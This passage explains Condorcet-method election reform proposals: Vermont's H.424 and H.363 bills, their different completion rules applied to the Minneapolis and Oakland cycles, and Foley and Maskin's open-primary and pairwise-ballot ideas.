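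Hooper tried again with the Vermont General Assembly's *H.363* (2025), this time with Kate Nugent of South Burlington. The new bill replaced the term "Condorcet winner" with "consistent majority winner" and changed the completion rule. If no candidate beats all the others, the two with the most first choices are compared, and the one preferred by more voters wins.

The second change is larger than it looks. Applied to the three-candidate ballots from the two American public elections with a known cycle, the bills elect different people both times:

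| | H.424 | H.363 |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis, 2021 | Arab | Worlobah |
| Oakland, 2022 | Resnick | Hutchinson |

With three candidates, the newer rule resolves a cycle exactly as instant-runoff voting would, so it may be easier to defend to people who already know that system. Neither version protects a centrist with few first choices against burying. In the Alaskan example in which Peltola's supporters bury Begich, Peltola would win under both versions.

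The second bill got no further than the first. It went to committee on 26 February 2025, and BillTrack50's *VT H0363* (2025) still listed it there at the end of May 2026, near the end of the two-year session.

### Consensus choice and ballots that ask about each pair

National campaigners have also looked for a friendlier name. *Making EVERY Vote Count*, the home page of a campaign site, calls Condorcet methods "Consensus Voting". Foley uses a similar term in the Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, written before the Texas primary run-off of May 2026. He proposes a single primary open to all candidates and voters. The three to five candidates with the most votes would advance to a general election decided by a Condorcet method.

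Foley mainly criticizes party primaries. In Texas, he thought Ken Paxton might defeat Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, although the wider electorate would almost certainly prefer Cornyn to Paxton and quite possibly to the Democrat, James Talarico. He counts 25 Republican senators who first entered the Senate by defeating a primary opponent whom most general-election voters would have preferred. No ballots record those preferences, so the figure depends on his judgement of each race.

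His proposal combines two reforms, and the open primary alone might produce much of the benefit. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, one of the seven Republicans who voted to convict Donald Trump in 2021, won re-election the next year under an open primary and instant-runoff voting. The pairwise count would change the result for a candidate such as Begich, who reached the general election but was eliminated in the instant runoff because too few voters ranked him first.

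In their own version, Foley and Maskin send three candidates to the general election and replace the ranked ballot with three questions, one for each pair. This would draw attention away from first choices. It would also simplify election night, because officials could publish three running totals and anyone could see at once whether a candidate was winning both of their contests.

The format suits a top-three election best, since five finalists would require ten questions. Voters could also give circular answers, as respondents could in the Danish poll about prime ministers. Officials could still include these ballots in the head-to-head totals, which are all that minimax by margins needs. But some completion rules, such as Maskin and Robinette's, need each voter's ranking. Officials would have to reconstruct it from the answers, which is impossible when they are circular. Maskin and Robinette's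 rule can also depend on who has the fewest first choices, which the new ballot is meant to hide.

Foley has also suggested "bracket voting", modelled on the last two rounds of the American college basketball tournament. A Condorcet winner would win any such knockout. If there is a cycle, the result could depend on which candidates meet in the semi-finals, much as the result in a legislature depends on the order of votes.

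Foley and Maskin want states to try several versions and compare how well they resist strategic voting, attract independent candidates and win public support. Vermont's opt-in bills would have allowed a smaller trial, in which a single town could test the method and then vote to stop using it.
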